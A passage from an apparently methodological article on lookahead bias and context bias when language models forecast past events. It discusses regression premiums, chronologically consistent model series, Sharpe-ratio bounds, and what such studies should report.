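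*r* = *β*₁*s*ᶜ + *β*₂(*s*ᵏ − *s*ᶜ) + error

where *r* is the return, *s*ᶜ the clean model's rating and *s*ᵏ the contaminated model's. The premium is *β*₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the two ratings. It measures what the contaminated rating adds when the clean one is already known.

A positive *β*₂ doesn't require any knowledge of the future. Rearranging the equation gives

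*r* = (*β*₁ − *β*₂)*s*ᶜ + *β*₂*s*ᵏ + error

so *β*₂ is simply the weight on the second rating. If two honest but imperfect readers rate the same headlines, averaging their ratings usually predicts returns better than using either one alone, and *β*₂ is positive. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data doesn't explain the premium, but two equally good readers would produce one too. A useful check would replace the 2024 model with another clean one, such as the model from two years before each headline. Only a premium larger than that model's would point to lookahead bias.

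He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They used GPT-4.1 to remove instruction examples that contained knowledge from after 1999. In their tests, no model correctly completed a prompt about a president or major event from after its cutoff, although the models correctly completed most prompts about earlier ones.

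These models are much weaker than commercial ones. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers only 13–17% of the time over those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small Alibaba model trained on about 31 times as much text.

He and colleagues use this weakness to argue for a lower bound. They simulated buying shares after good headlines and betting against them after bad ones from 2007 to 2023, and measured the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. Their clean models reached 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both of which may have memorized the outcomes. If either of these two models would still do at least as well as the clean ones without memorized outcomes, its Sharpe ratio would be at least 0.95, which is 62% of Qwen's result and 54% of Llama's. The remainder could come from leakage, better language skills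 or both.

He and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the comparison models are larger and were trained on more data. But they also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38 despite possible leakage, so more training text doesn't guarantee better results on this task. The Sharpe ratios are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.25 when measured over sixteen and a half years. The bound is therefore an estimate that depends on a plausible assumption.

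He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest, because the models with the latest cutoffs did not perform best in earlier periods. Yan and colleagues likewise found no significant premium for ChronoGPT, but found one for the other two series. A small model may have little lookahead bias because it remembers little, so the finding can't be extended to models that are hundreds of times larger.

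### Context bias without leakage

Even if a researcher removed all leakage, a past score could still be better than a future one. Let *m*₀(past) and *m*₀(future) be the model's honest Brier scores in the two periods, and let *L* be the improvement from leakage. The measured score is *m*₀(past) − *L*, so it falls short of the future score by

*L* + [*m*₀(future) − *m*₀(past)]

The part in brackets includes context bias. Suppose a model scores 0.16, where lower is better, and leakage lowered that score by 0.02. Without leakage, it would score 0.18 for dates when its training data covered the latest speeches and news reports. A year after its cutoff, it no longer has this background and scores 0.21. The score corrected for leakage is therefore still 0.03 better than the model's score a year after its cutoff.

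Researchers can reduce this bias by supplying the same kind of background for past and future forecasts, as Hansen and colleagues do with economic data and survey results. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that the supplied material may still be incomplete. A search tool can add more, but then researchers must keep pages published after the forecast date out of the backtest.

Another solution is to use a series of dated models, which lets researchers choose how out of date the model is. In Yan and colleagues' clean setup, the training data ends at most twelve months before each headline. That suits a user who replaces the model every January. A user who expects to keep a model for two years should test each dated model on headlines from two years after its cutoff. A single model with a date limit can't provide this test, even if it follows the limit perfectly, because its training cutoff comes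 after all the past dates it is tested on.

### What a study should report

Readers can interpret an in-sample figure only if they can judge how much the model knew and where its advantage came from. A study should therefore report:

- the exact model version, its stated training cutoff and the date of the queries
- the full prompt, including any background supplied, and the sampling settings, with results for other reasonable settings
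- how accurately the model recalls the outcomes when asked directly
- errors for each period, next to those of the benchmark, so that readers can see whether one surprising year accounts for the result
- whether the forecasts change when the prompt gives a false date, as they did for all three models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested
- results for outcomes that became known after the model's release, with the number of forecasts and the uncertainty

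A study that adjusts its scores for leakage should state which control model it used and why that model's legitimate knowledge should fade at the same rate as the tested model's.

Some claims are valid even when a date limit was the only safeguard. Researchers can report a model's average forecast error on a given set of past dates. If the model failed to beat the professionals even with leakage and fresh background knowledge in its favor, this is also a reason to doubt that it beats them. That reason is weaker if the model may have used less information than the limit allowed, as GPT-4o perhaps did when it forecast share prices under a strict limit.

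Higher in-sample accuracy doesn't establish that one prompt is better than another. GPT-4o's forecasts of closing values showed that changing a prompt's wording can alter how much a model recalls, so one prompt can score higher just because it prompts more recall. Similarly, a model that reproduces past survey results may have learned them from the published surveys, so the match doesn't show that the model could replace a future survey.

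A date limit alone cannot support the claim that a model would have beaten the professionals at the time. It also cannot show which of two models forecasts better, unless independent evidence shows that leakage helped both about equally or too little to change their ranking.
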